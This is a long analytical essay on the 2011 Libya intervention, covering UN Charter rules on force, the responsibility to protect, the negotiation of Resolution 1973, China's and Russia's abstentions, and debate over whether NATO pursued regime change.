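# Libya 2011, China, Russia and the case for using force to protect people

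## When does international law allow force to protect people, and what happened in Libya?

On 17 March 2011 the United Nations Security Council authorised member states to use force in Libya to protect civilians from the troops of Muammar Gaddafi, who had ruled the country for 42 years. China and Russia could each have vetoed the decision, but neither did. A coalition of states began bombing two days later, and NATO, the North Atlantic military alliance, soon took over the campaign. By the end of October rebels held the whole country and Gaddafi was dead. China and Russia complained that NATO had used a mandate to protect people to justify removing a government, and from October 2011 they vetoed Council resolutions on Syria. Their complaint is relevant to any later claim that force is justified because it saves people, including the claim that attacking another state's AI program would protect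 humanity.

Both sides of the quarrel argued from the same few articles of the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation.

### The Charter's rules on force

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars states from using or threatening force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence". Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, which would seem to include how a government treats its own population. But Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, the part of the Charter on threats to the peace. A war like the one in Libya is legally possible only because of this exception.

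States can lawfully fight on two grounds, one of which is self-defence. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs" against a UN member. The defender must report to the Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Because this right belongs to states under attack, it gives outsiders no obvious ground for rescuing a population from its own government.

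The other ground for using force is a Security Council decision under Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39). It can then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, transport links or diplomatic relations (Article 41). If it considers that these "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate", it may take military action by air, sea or land (Article 42). The words "would be" allow the Council to turn to force without first trying sanctions. Article 39 does not mention civilians, so a Council that wants to protect them has to treat their situation as a threat to international peace. The Charter does not define such a threat, so the finding depends largely on what enough members will vote for.

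The Charter's drafters expected the Council to have troops of its own. States were to place forces at its disposal through special agreements under Article 43, and a committee of the permanent members' chiefs of staff was to direct them strategically under Article 47. States never concluded those agreements, so the Council instead authorises willing states to take "all necessary measures", its standard phrase for force, and those states run the operation themselves. A permanent member that dislikes how they run it cannot withdraw the authority alone, because that would need another resolution, which the states doing the fighting may be able to veto.

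The veto comes from Article 27. The Council has fifteen members, five of them permanent: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A decision on anything but procedure needs nine votes in favour, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". If a permanent member votes no, the resolution fails however many others support it. In the Council's practice, an abstention by a permanent member does not block a resolution, although the clause read literally might seem to require all five to vote yes. The Libya resolution passed with ten votes in favour and five abstentions, including China's and Russia's. If either had voted against, it would have failed. Abstentions do not count towards the nine votes, so the resolution would also have failed, without any veto, if two of its ten supporters had abstained.

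### From humanitarian intervention to the responsibility to protect

Humanitarian intervention means using force in another state, without its consent, to stop mass suffering there. There is little legal objection when the UN Security Council authorises it. The dispute is over whether states may intervene when the Council will not authorise it. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo without the Council's authority, and China and Russia both opposed the war.

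Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, asked governments that year and again in 2000 how they should respond to a Rwanda or a Srebrenica if intervention is an unacceptable assault on sovereignty, according to the United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect*. UN peacekeepers had failed to prevent both massacres in the 1990s. Canada set up a commission to answer his question, led by Gareth Evans of Australia and Mohamed Sahnoun of Algeria. Its 2001 report named the idea the responsibility to protect, or R2P. The commission borrowed the Sudanese diplomat Francis Deng's idea that sovereignty gives a state duties towards its population as well as protection from foreign interference. In its view, when a state is unwilling or unable to perform those duties, or is itself doing the killing, a residual responsibility passes to other states.

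Heads of state and government adopted a narrower version at the UN World Summit of September 2005. In paragraph 138 of the Summit's Outcome Document, they accepted that each state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Under paragraph 139, other states are to help by diplomatic, humanitarian and other peaceful means. The leaders also declared themselves "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, "on a case-by-case basis" and under Chapter VII if necessary, when peaceful means are inadequate and national authorities "manifestly fail" to protect their people. The text created no new ground for force, so a state that wanted to bomb another to stop a genocide still needed the Council's vote. Nor did it oblige the Council to act, since the leaders said they were prepared to act case by case but did not promise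 to do so.

Annan's successor, Ban Ki-moon, divided the commitment into three "pillars" in his 2009 United Nations report, *Implementing the responsibility to protect*. Pillar one is the state's duty to protect its own population, pillar two is other states' help in meeting that duty, and pillar three is a timely and decisive collective response when a state manifestly fails to meet it. Ban complained that people understood pillar three too narrowly, as a choice between war and doing nothing. His counter-example was Kenya in early 2008, where outside mediation helped to stop the bloodshed after a disputed election. He insisted that any measure under Chapter VII needs the Council's authorisation and that, "until Member States decide otherwise", R2P covers only the four crimes. He wrote that extending it to HIV/AIDS, climate change or natural disasters would undermine the 2005 agreement.

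R2P has limited legal force. The United Nations describes the two paragraphs as a political commitment that rests on older legal duties, such as the duty to prevent and punish genocide. Governments that disagree about other aspects of R2P tend to accept this description. In 2025, a United States representative called R2P political and not legally binding, according to Global Issues' *Does the UN Overstep Its Responsibility to Protect Mandate?* (2025).

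### What China and Russia accepted in 2005

Both governments endorsed the Outcome Document, China after some resistance. According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), China took the hardest line against intervention during the drafting of the R2P text and warned that self-interested states would abuse it. Three months before the Summit, the Chinese foreign ministry set out the government's terms in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on the United Nations* (2005). China conceded that a massive humanitarian crisis is a legitimate concern of the international community. It also called for prudence in judging whether a government can and will protect its citizens, and added, "No reckless intervention should be allowed." China said that only the Security Council could decide on force, that regional organisations needed its authorisation beforehand, and that nobody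 should amend or reinterpret Article 51. It rejected general criteria for the use of force as unrealistic and preferred to leave each case to the Council, which is more or less what paragraph 139 provides.

China's position paper called for respect for the opinions of "the country and the regional organization concerned". In the paragraph they adopted, the Summit's leaders promised cooperation with regional organisations "as appropriate" but did not mention the target government's consent. Teitt (2016), in *China and the Responsibility to Protect*, nevertheless describes host-state consent as official Chinese policy and sums up the country's stance as "committed but cautious".

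Russia's reading was close to China's. In *Statement at the July 2009 GA Debate on RtoP*, Margelov (2009), the Russian president's special representative for Africa, called the 2005 wording "very clear and plain". He said that when peaceful means fail and a state is manifestly not protecting its people, intervention should be exceptional and fully in line with the Charter. He warned against applying the idea hastily to particular countries and thought the conditions for building institutions around it did not yet exist. Rae and Orchard (2016), in *Russia and the Responsibility to Protect*, trace part of this wariness to NATO's wars in the former Yugoslavia, which fed a belief inside Russia that the West was exploiting Russian weakness. They say Russia has generally allowed resolutions under the first two pillars to pass but has suspected that the third could be cover for Western interventions.

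Still, the two governments had agreed that mass atrocities inside a country can be the Council's business, and that the Council can respond with force even if the country's rulers object. They presumably accepted this because each could veto the use of force in any given case. Neither withdrew that commitment after Libya. Russia's delegate reaffirmed it as a set of "political obligations" in the *General Assembly Debate Statement* (2012). China's delegate also reaffirmed it in the *Statement by the People’s Republic of China at the Informal Interactive Dialogue* (2014), where he tied R2P to the four crimes and asked all parties not to expand it.

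### Libya, February to October 2011

The Libyan uprising followed the protests in Tunisia and Egypt that began the Arab Spring. Demonstrators at first wanted Gaddafi to step down and free elections to follow, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Operation Unified Protector in Libya*, and the protests turned into an armed revolt after government troops put them down with brute force. In Benghazi, the main city in the east, the repression killed dozens of protesters within a few days in February, according to NATO (2012).

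The Security Council responded on 26 February with Resolution 1970, whose text is in the United Nations' *In Swift, Decisive Action, Security Council Imposes Tough Measures on Libyan Regime* (2011). The Council demanded an end to the violence and imposed an arms embargo. It banned named officials and members of Gaddafi's family from travelling and froze the assets of some of them. It also referred events in Libya since 15 February to the International Criminal Court, which tries individuals for the gravest crimes. These measures fell under Article 41, so none involved force. The Council invoked Chapter VII without explicitly stating that Libya was a threat to the peace.

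All fifteen members, including China and Russia, voted in favour, even though three of the five permanent members had not joined the court to which they were referring Libya. India's ambassador pointed this out in the UN Security Council's *6491st meeting* (2011). Libya's own diplomats in New York had turned against Gaddafi, and the day before the vote they had begged the Council for a "swift, decisive and courageous resolution". Their ambassador had endorsed the referral in a letter. This made it less clear whether Libya had consented, since its accredited envoys were asking for measures that its rulers plainly did not want.

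Council members already disagreed about what they had voted for. The text invokes R2P only in a line where the Council recalled the Libyan authorities' responsibility to protect their population, which is only pillar one. France's ambassador, Gérard Araud, took this to include a responsibility of the international community to intervene when states fail. Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said that a settlement was possible only by political means and that the resolution did not sanction forceful interference, even indirectly. Churkin was right about the wording. China's ambassador, Li Baodong, explained his vote by the "special situation" in Libya and the views of Arab and African countries.

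The sanctions did not stop the fighting. Government forces retook rebel towns and moved east towards Benghazi. NATO sent surveillance aircraft to the region on 8 March and ships two days later. On 10 March the African Union set up a committee of leaders to seek a political solution, and on 12 March the League of Arab States asked the Council for a no-fly zone, a ban on military flights that outside air forces would enforce. At the Council's meeting on the evening of 17 March, the British ambassador said that the regime was about to attack Benghazi, and the French foreign minister, Alain Juppé, said that perhaps only hours remained. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves ‘No-Fly Zone’ over Libya* (2011), the Council adopted Resolution 1973 by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution authorised "all necessary measures"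 to protect civilians.

A US-led coalition launched the first strikes on 19 March, and French aircraft were in action near Benghazi that afternoon. According to NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Final Mission Stats* (2011), NATO ships began enforcing the arms embargo on 23 March and its aircraft began enforcing the no-fly zone on 25 March. KION's *2011 Libya Civil War Fast Facts* reports that President Obama told Americans on 28 March that the coalition had stopped Gaddafi's advance, and that two days later Libya's foreign minister, Moussa Koussa, arrived in Britain and announced his resignation. On 31 March NATO took sole command of the international military effort, which it called Operation Unified Protector.

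The war then went on for seven months. On 14 April, foreign ministers of NATO and its partner states met in Berlin and agreed to continue the operation until attacks on civilians had ended, government forces had withdrawn to their bases and humanitarian aid could move freely. In June, NATO's defence ministers decided to keep going for as long as it took. Opposition forces had taken Tripoli, the capital, by 22 August. On 16 September, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2009, which created a UN support mission for Libya. NATO took the resolution as reaffirming its mandate to protect civilians.

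Gaddafi died on 20 October, as his last stronghold, the coastal city of Sirte, fell to opposition forces. NATO's governing council made a preliminary decision the next day to end the operation and confirmed it a week later. The mission ended at 11:59 p.m. Libyan time on 31 October 2011, and NATO's ships left for their home ports the following day.

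## Why did China and Russia let Resolution 1973 pass?

NATO fought for seven months on the authority of a single resolution, and much of the later dispute is about what it allowed. China and Russia both objected to parts of the resolution when they let it pass. It is harder to establish why they did not block it, because the evidence is mostly official statements, a public row in Moscow and interviews with diplomats who had their own performance to defend.

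### What the resolution allowed

In Resolution 1973, adopted on 17 March, the Council determined that the situation in Libya "continues to constitute a threat to international peace and security". The word "continues" is slightly odd, since the Council had not called the situation a threat in Resolution 1970, but the finding gave it the legal basis it needed under Article 39 to authorise force.

Paragraph 4, which contains the broadest power, let states take "all necessary measures" to protect "civilians and civilian populated areas under threat of attack", including in Benghazi. They could act alone or through a regional organisation, provided they had notified the Secretary-General. A "civilian populated area" can be a whole city, and states could act before it was attacked. The wording was not limited to attacks by one side, so on paper it also covered people in towns loyal to Gaddafi.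 It applied "notwithstanding" the arms embargo in Resolution 1970, so states could argue that they were allowed to send weapons to the rebels if this would protect civilians.

The one hard limit in paragraph 4 was its exclusion of "a foreign occupation force of any form on any part of Libyan territory". Occupation usually means control of territory, so this arguably left room for small numbers of foreign soldiers, such as advisers or rescue teams. Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, seems to have thought some ground action was possible. In Interfax's *Expressions like "crusades" unacceptable with respect to situation in Libya* (2011), he says Russia will not join any ground operations but does not entirely rule out others mounting them.

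Paragraphs 6 to 8 separately established the no-fly zone. Paragraph 6 banned all flights in Libyan airspace. Paragraph 7 exempted humanitarian and evacuation flights, the enforcing states' own aircraft and any other flights those states deemed to be "for the benefit of the Libyan people". Paragraph 8 authorised all necessary measures to enforce the ban. If the Council had adopted only these paragraphs, states could have bombed airfields and air defences but would have had little authority to attack a column of tanks on the road to Benghazi, for which they needed paragraph 4.

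The intervening states had to report what they did, but they did not need anyone's approval. They had to tell the Secretary-General immediately about any measures they took under paragraph 4, and he had to pass this on to the Council. When they enforced the flight ban, they also had to inform the head of the Arab League and supply a "concept of operations", an outline of how they meant to conduct the mission. They did not have to supply one when using the much broader power in paragraph 4. The Secretary-General had to report to the Council within seven days and then every month.

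The resolution had no end date. It did not define when Libya's civilians would count as safe, and it limited targets only by the general purpose of protecting civilians. In paragraph 28 the Council said it was ready to strengthen, suspend or lift the measures, but it tied any review to the Libyan authorities' compliance and did not mention the conduct of the intervening states. The permanent members among those states could veto any attempt to withdraw the mandate. With an expiry date, the intervening states would have needed a renewal, which China or Russia could have vetoed.

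### The negotiations in New York

The British, who led the drafting on Libya, wrote a first draft of the resolution with no provision on military force, according to *Power in practice* (Adler-Nissen and Pouliot, 2014). The paper reconstructs the negotiations from 50 interviews. Of these, 36 took place in New York and included diplomats from 13 of the Council's 15 members. The Americans were not comfortable with a mandate for a no-fly zone alone. Some diplomats at first suspected that Washington was bluffing, asking for so much that somebody would veto the text and spare it from having to fight. Late on 15 March it became clear that the White House was serious. On 16 March the American ambassador, Susan Rice, explained to the Council what an intervention would involve. This unpleasantly surprised the Germans, who had been working on sanctions.

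The British then needed wording that satisfied Washington without offending the Arab League, which did not want Western troops in Libya. Lebanon, the only Arab state on the Council, suggested ruling out a foreign occupation. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot call this compromise key to overcoming Russia's opposition. They also report that the French put the British text "in blue", the final form for a vote, early so that the Council would deal with it first. One diplomat told them that nobody had done this before and that it left the Russians at a loss.

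Speed also helped the sponsors, because sceptics had little time to hold side meetings or organise a counter-proposal. The Americans asked whether members wanted another Srebrenica. The ambassador of Bosnia and Herzegovina, where the Srebrenica massacre had taken place, told the Council that air strikes had eventually brought peace there. Diplomats asked one another whether they wanted to wake up to find that Benghazi no longer existed. Russia and others were sceptical but, according to one diplomat, did not have enough information to call this picture false. Another diplomat thought a veto would have been so damaging to China or Russia that they could hardly have sustained it.

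These interviews are good evidence of how the text took shape, but weaker evidence of why China and Russia abstained. Adler-Nissen and Pouliot decline to explain the war by motives, which they consider often impossible to determine. Diplomats have an obvious interest in crediting diplomacy, and the remark about the drawbacks of a veto appears to come from a country without one. Russia's president later said that he himself had given the instruction to abstain. The occupation clause may have made that decision easier, but clever procedure in New York is unlikely to have decided it.

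Two of the yes votes were in doubt until the end. South Africa's mission had no instructions until the last minute, and the Council delayed the vote to wait for them. Nigeria had decided to vote with South Africa, and the resolution would have failed without both votes. So China and Russia had to decide how to vote without knowing whether the resolution would pass, and abstaining might have prevented the war without either of them having to use a veto. It is not known whether anyone in Beijing or Moscow reasoned this way.

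### What the two governments said on the night

In the end South Africa and Nigeria voted yes, as did Bosnia and Herzegovina, Colombia, France, Gabon, Lebanon, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States. The resolution passed by ten votes to none, with five abstentions.

Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador, said that the sponsors had not followed the Council's usual practice and had left many questions unanswered, including who would enforce the resolution, how, and what the limits of engagement would be. He complained, according to the verbatim record of the meeting, that the draft had been "morphing before our very eyes". The interviews support his complaint, since the text at first had no provision on force but within days authorised its use. Churkin argued that an immediate ceasefire was the best way to save lives, and said that Russia had already pressed for a resolution demanding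 one, which it had put forward on 16 March, the day before the vote. He welcomed the demand for a ceasefire in paragraph 1 of Resolution 1973, but warned of unpredicted consequences and further instability in the region.

Li Baodong, China's ambassador, who was presiding over the Council that month, spoke last. He said China always opposed the use of force before peaceful means were exhausted. China had asked specific questions about the draft but received no answers, so it had "serious difficulty" with it. He said China had still let the resolution pass out of regard for the requests of the Arab League and the African Union.

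Churkin and Li had both put their worries about open-ended force on record before the first strike, Churkin more explicitly. The other abstainers raised similar concerns. India did not know who would enforce the measures. Germany saw a real risk of large-scale loss of life and a protracted war that might draw in the region. Brazil thought that paragraph 4 went beyond what the Arab League had asked for and might do "more harm than good" to the people it was meant to protect.

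Lebanon, the United Kingdom and Colombia also told the Council that the Libyan government had lost its legitimacy. Germany abstained, but its ambassador said the Council's message to Gaddafi and his associates was that "their time is over". States that voted for the text stressed that their only objective was to protect civilians, and Rice said that the Libyan people should decide Libya's future. From these statements, China and Russia could foresee a war that went beyond its stated purpose, but they also had assurances that it would not, and their later accusation against NATO relies on those assurances.

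### Russia: Medvedev's decision

Until Libya, Moscow had felt compelled to veto Western uses of force against sovereign states, according to Aspenia online's *Moscow’s Careful Stance on Libya* (2011). When the West bombed or invaded anyway, as in Yugoslavia and Iraq, it lacked a UN mandate, so Russia could at least call the war illegal. By abstaining on Resolution 1973, Russia allowed the West a mandate and gave up that objection.

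Within four days of the vote, Russia's two most powerful politicians were arguing publicly about the resolution. On 21 March, Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, told workers at a ballistic missile factory in Votkinsk that it was "defective and flawed" and "allows everything" (The Moscow Times, 2011). He likened it to a medieval call for crusades and compared the war to the invasion of Iraq. He conceded that Gaddafi's government was undemocratic but did not think this justified intervention. In the version of his remarks on his official website, which the Hoover Institution reproduced in English, he said the text "authorizes anyone to take any measures against a sovereign state".

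Medvedev answered a few hours later. He called talk of crusades unacceptable because it could lead to a clash of civilisations. He told reporters, according to Interfax, that the resolution was not wrong and broadly reflected Russia's understanding of events in Libya, "but not to the full extent". He described the abstention as a "qualified refusal from vetoing, proceeding from the consequences that were quite clear", and said he had instructed the foreign ministry accordingly. OSW (2011), a Warsaw research institute, noted two days later that he regretted the civilian deaths but had not explicitly condemned the way the coalition was fighting. On 23 March the Duma, Russia's lower house of parliament, adopted a statement that tried to reconcile the two men's positions.

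The argument between Putin and Medvedev is useful but limited evidence of what Russia's leaders knew. Putin thought the text permitted practically anything, and Medvedev said he had understood the consequences. Neither claimed to have misread it. Some Russian officials were already implying that the coalition had tricked them. An opinion piece in The Moscow Times called this childish, since nobody could enforce the resolution without striking Libya's air defences, aircraft and ground forces.

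 Medvedev could have foreseen air strikes on tanks without foreseeing seven months of them.

The disagreement between Putin and Medvedev also helps to narrow down the explanations for the abstention. Putin knew about the Arab League's request and Gaddafi's isolation as well as Medvedev did, but they did not persuade him. The two men seem to have differed in how much they valued good relations with the West. Cimmino (2011), in *Moscow’s Perspectives on War in Libya*, connects the abstention with a foreign policy centred on modernisation and cooperation with Western Europe and the United States. Obama had been trying to improve ties with Moscow, and Russia wanted to join the World Trade Organization. According to the White House account in The Moscow Times (2011), Obama told Medvedev in a telephone call after the vote that he supported Russia's accession that year and would work with Congress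 on permanent normal trade relations. The call is circumstantial evidence at best, since it came after the vote and Obama might well have backed the bid anyway.

Russia also had little to lose by being accommodating over Libya. An article in the journal Russia in Global Affairs argued that by 2010 Russia saw itself as a regional power whose vital interests were geographically limited. It would fight for those interests, as it had in South Ossetia in 2008, but it treated problems elsewhere as "bargaining opportunities" or as not its direct concern. Medvedev showed little attachment to Gaddafi, whom he described as someone nobody in the West would talk to. He kept diplomatic relations with Libya and offered to mediate, but said it was unclear whom Russia could talk to there.

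### China: no company for a veto

Li's stated reason for not blocking the resolution only partly fits the text. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone and for safe areas in places exposed to shelling, and the African Union had set up a committee to mediate. Neither step went as far as paragraph 4. Brazil, which also took the League's call into account, said it had doubts partly because the paragraph went further than that call. Still, all three African members of the Council and its one Arab member voted yes, so a Chinese veto would have overridden all four.

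In a March 2011 article on the website of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, Yun Sun argued that the prospect of vetoing alone, against regional opinion, weighed heavily in Beijing. She counted only six Chinese vetoes since 1971. In the two most recent, on Burma in 2007 and Zimbabwe in 2008, Russia had also vetoed, and the regional organisations concerned had not fully supported the sanctions. On Libya, Russia did not veto, and the Arab League, the African Union and the Organization of the Islamic Conference had all condemned Gaddafi's conduct. A lone veto would have made China the state that sabotaged the rescue of Libyan civilians. China had also abstained in 1990, when the Council authorised force against Iraq. According to Sun, Western countries in return softened the hostility that had followed the Tiananmen killings.

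China had few reasons to do Gaddafi a favour. His son had invited Taiwan's president to visit, which led to a stopover in Libya in 2006. Later that year Gaddafi skipped a summit of African leaders in Beijing and sent a deputy foreign minister instead. In 2009 his foreign minister accused China of invading Africa. These grievances explain why China would not make a special effort to save him, but they explain little else, because China usually objects to intervention on grounds of sovereignty, whether or not it likes the ruler.

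China had already evacuated its citizens from Libya when the Council voted on Resolution 1973 on 17 March, so the need to protect them does not explain why it let the resolution pass, though this is another common suggestion. China sent a warship and military transport aircraft to help with the evacuation. According to *Evolving Norms of Protection* (Shesterinina, 2016), 35,860 citizens had been brought home by 3 March, the entire Chinese population of Libya. Concern for them could have influenced China's earlier vote for Resolution 1970 on 26 February, when the evacuation was still under way.

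Fung (2020), in *China and Intervention at the UN Security Council*, argues that China was concerned about its status, which she defines in remarks published by Singapore Management University as a state's standing in the eyes of its peers. China wants recognition from two groups of peers, the great powers and the developing countries of the global South. Gaddafi had made the matter more sensitive by citing the Tiananmen killings as a parallel to his own repression. Both groups wanted a strong response on Resolution 1970, so China voted yes. The developing countries disagreed among themselves about the no-fly zone, and abstaining was the choice least likely to offend anyone.

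Fung's account has an advantage over explanations that rely on the danger to civilians, because that danger grew between the two votes while China's support shrank. But China's usual dislike of force explains the same change, since Resolution 1970 contained only sanctions and a referral to the court. Status is also hard to separate from the fear of isolation that Sun describes, because both would lead China to avoid a lone veto. Telling them apart would require knowing what China would have done if Russia had vetoed. Sun's examples suggest that China might have vetoed too, in which case Medvedev's instruction did much to settle China's vote as well as Russia's. On Fung's view, the great powers and the Arab states would still have given China a reason not to veto.

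### Did either state endorse R2P?

In Resolution 1973, as in Resolution 1970, the Council mentioned only the responsibility of the Libyan authorities to protect their own population. This is pillar one of R2P, which China and Russia had never disputed. The Council did not say that this responsibility had passed to anyone else. Ban Ki-moon went further, calling the resolution historic and saying it affirmed the international community's determination to fulfil its responsibility to protect.

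Churkin and Li did not use R2P to justify their abstentions either. Shesterinina surveyed Chinese statements at the UN and media coverage in English and Chinese, and found no official who mentioned R2P when explaining the vote. China regarded R2P as a concept still under discussion and had said that states must not use it to pressure others. Officials instead cited regional support and the "special circumstances" in Libya, a phrase that limits how far the vote can serve as a precedent. She thinks an older UN framework, the protection of civilians in armed conflict, better explains the vote. China accepted that framework, under which the Council had declared in 2000 that deliberate attacks on civilians may threaten international peace.

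That reading is plausible, but China also wanted the host government's consent for protective operations under the older framework, and Libya's government had not given it. Shesterinina's evidence shows which arguments China was comfortable making, but these may not be the reasons it abstained. Zheng Chen (2016), in *China and the responsibility to protect*, argues that fear for the security of its own regime leads China to constrain R2P, while its wish to be seen as a responsible power makes it more flexible in particular crises. One would roughly expect that combination to produce an abstention with reservations.

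Medvedev came closer to approval when he said the resolution broadly matched Russia's understanding of the situation. But he was defending a decision about Libya and did not present it as a general principle.

In practice, though, both governments had allowed the Council to authorise force to protect people from a government that had not agreed to it. Two days after the vote, China's foreign ministry announced "serious reservations with part of the resolution". Sun took this to mean the words "all necessary measures". She wrote that Beijing saw them as a blank cheque for Western military action in the name of humanitarianism, and that they raised the question of whether anyone would apply the precedent to China if its government were ever in Gaddafi's position.

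## Did NATO turn civilian protection into regime change?

China and Russia began to object within days of the first strike. On 22 March the Chinese foreign ministry called for an immediate ceasefire and said it opposed the abuse of force. On 28 March Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said the coalition was intervening in what was essentially a civil war and that the resolution did not authorize this. Putin, visiting Denmark in late April, asked who had given anyone the right to execute Gaddafi. In a Council debate on 10 May, Li Baodong said nobody should attempt regime change or join a civil war "under the guise of protecting civilians". In October Russia cited NATO's conduct in Libya when it vetoed a resolution on Syria.

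Russia was less consistent than this suggests. At the G8 summit in Deauville at the end of May, Medvedev joined Western leaders in declaring that Gaddafi had lost all legitimacy and had to go. After that, Russia could still object to NATO using force to remove him, but it had accepted that he should leave.

Three questions need separate answers: whether NATO exceeded its mandate, whether Western governments meant to remove Gaddafi from the start, and whether the war saved lives. NATO could have exceeded its mandate without planning to, and it could have broken the law while saving thousands of people.

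### What NATO hit

By the end of October, according to NATO, its aircraft had flown over 26,500 sorties, or single flights by one aircraft. Over 9,700 of these were strike sorties, flights to find and attack targets, whether or not the crew dropped a bomb. NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011) described all the strike sorties as protecting Libyans from attack or the threat of attack. Phinney's *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (2014) points out that the campaign was much less intense than the one over Kosovo, where NATO flew 38,000 sorties in 78 days. Over Libya, the air command could launch just under 70 strike sorties a day at its peak, across a country he compares in size to Alaska.

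NATO's final figures were over 5,900 military targets destroyed, including over 600 tanks or armoured vehicles and over 400 artillery pieces or rocket launchers. NATO's *Operation UNIFIED PROTECTOR Protection of Civilians and Civilian-Populated Areas* (2011) gives the same totals as of 25 September, so the final figures probably leave out whatever NATO destroyed in the last five weeks, when it flew roughly another 700 strike sorties. By then Gaddafi had lost the capital and his forces held little more than a few towns and parts of the southern desert.

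Tanks and rocket launchers outside a besieged city are legitimate targets on almost any reading of the mandate. The harder cases include the at least 400 command and control centres that NATO also struck, "to halt the Qadhafi regime's ability to give orders to its forces". Many of them were in or around Tripoli, far from the threatened towns. NATO had a reasonable military argument, since an order to shell Misrata, a rebel-held city on the western coast, might well come from a headquarters in the capital. But according to Phinney, the air command's strategists treated the cohesion of Gaddafi's regime as their main target, and around Tripoli they wanted to damage its credibility as well as its ability to threaten people. Damaging a government's credibility is a political aim, even if it also makes attacks on civilians less likely.

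Command centres were also places where Gaddafi might be. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary until the end of June 2011, told The New York Times in 2016 that people hoped almost every day that Gaddafi would be in one of them. His account casts doubt on NATO's insistence that it was not trying to kill Gaddafi. It doesn't show that any particular strike was illegal, because a headquarters directing attacks on civilians remains a lawful target whoever is inside.

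Alan Kuperman, an American political scientist and persistent critic of the war, says in *Lessons from Libya*, published in International Security, that NATO bombed forces that were retreating and others in Sirte, Gaddafi's home town, where they posed no threat to civilians. The first example is weaker than it looks, because a retreating army can return, as Gaddafi's did more than once that spring. Sirte is more damaging to NATO's case, because its residents largely supported the government and the main danger to them in September and October came from the fighting as rebels besieged the city.

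Paragraph 4 protected those residents too, and Phinney says NATO's leaders had not limited strikes to government forces. He says the strikes concentrated on Gaddafi's side because government troops acted on their leader's threats, while towns welcomed the rebels as liberators. That was true of Benghazi and Misrata, but according to Kuperman, the victorious rebels also expelled 30,000 mostly black residents from the town of Tawergha. NATO is not known to have struck rebel forces to protect people in Tawergha or Sirte.

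The last notable strike came on the morning of 20 October, when Gaddafi tried to escape from Sirte in a convoy of about 75 vehicles. NATO aircraft hit one vehicle, which scattered the rest, and then hit about ten more in a group driving south. Rebel fighters found Gaddafi hiding in a drainage pipe and killed him. NATO said that the vehicles carried weapons and ammunition and threatened civilians, and that it had not known Gaddafi was there. It may well not have known, but its claim that the convoy threatened civilians is weak because the convoy was fleeing, although the armed men in it could have attacked somebody later. NATO had been more cautious elsewhere. Liam Fox, then the British defence secretary, later told MPs that it had left convoys heading south out of Libya alone because civilians might have been in the trucks.

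### Offensives, weapons and advisers

The resolution ruled out an occupation force, and Western governments did not want to send combat troops anyway, so the rebels did most of the fighting on the ground. Every strike that stopped a government attack also helped the rebels advance. In the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the committee's chairman suggested to Lord Richards, the former head of the British armed forces, that "we were their air force, in effect". Richards accepted that air power had been vital, but doubted that Gaddafi would have fallen in the way he did without the Libyan militias and Britain's Arab allies. He said Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had played a major part on the ground.

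NATO meanwhile enforced an arms embargo that its members did not apply to the rebels. At sea it hailed over 3,100 vessels, boarded around 300 and turned away eleven. France admitted in late June that it had parachuted weapons to rebels in the mountains south-west of Tripoli. According to Kuperman, outside help for the rebels included weapons, training and the covert deployment of hundreds of Qatari soldiers.

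France could rely on paragraph 4's exception to the embargo, and it defended the airdrops, roughly, as a way to let besieged villagers protect themselves. But in August, fighters from the same mountains joined the advance on Tripoli. A state that arms people to defend themselves cannot easily stop them from attacking later, and nothing suggests that France tried.

The foreign advisers are less of a legal problem. Richards recalled a few British liaison officers, mostly in the rear areas. When asked whether British forces were directing air strikes from among the rebels, Fox said there were "mentoring teams on the ground" and then talked about surveillance aircraft. Neither these small teams nor several hundred Qataris amounted to an occupation force. But Fox also said that Britain had chosen to implement the resolution partly by helping the rebels organise themselves better. He treated making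 one side in the civil war more effective as a way of carrying out the mandate, which is close to what Lavrov had complained about in March.

### The ceasefires and the demand that Gaddafi go

The African Union's committee of leaders asked to fly to Libya on 20 March, the day after the bombing began, but did not get permission. Its members reached Tripoli on 10 April with a plan for a ceasefire, humanitarian aid, talks between the two sides and a transition period. Gaddafi accepted the plan in principle. The rebels in Benghazi rejected it the next day because it did not require him to leave.

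Western governments had reason to doubt Gaddafi's word, because his troops had kept moving towards Benghazi after his foreign minister announced a ceasefire on 18 March. But nobody tested the April offer. Kuperman says the rebels repeatedly turned down government proposals that could have ended the violence, and that NATO kept helping them anyway. Richards thought the allies could have insisted on some kind of ceasefire, because the rebels depended on their support. He remembered that the rebels had the momentum and felt no need to stop.

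In the same week, Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France, published a joint article in The New York Times. They wrote that their mandate was to protect civilians and that "It is not to remove Qaddafi by force." They also wrote that they could not imagine a future for Libya with Gaddafi in power, and that NATO had to continue its operations as long as he remained in power. The first statement stayed within the resolution, but the last more or less contradicted it by making Gaddafi's departure a condition for ending the war.

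NATO and partner foreign ministers set looser conditions in Berlin on 14 April, covering attacks, troop withdrawals and aid. Phinney adds that they wanted a "credible and verifiable ceasefire" leading to a genuine political transition. In principle Gaddafi could have met the military conditions while still in power. Fox told the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2016) that regime change "was never the objective" and that there had been no plan for it. He thought it would have been politically acceptable if Gaddafi had stopped attacking civilians and announced a peaceful transition of power. That again meant Gaddafi giving up power, although Fox evidently saw a difference between persuading a ruler to leave and setting out to overthrow him.

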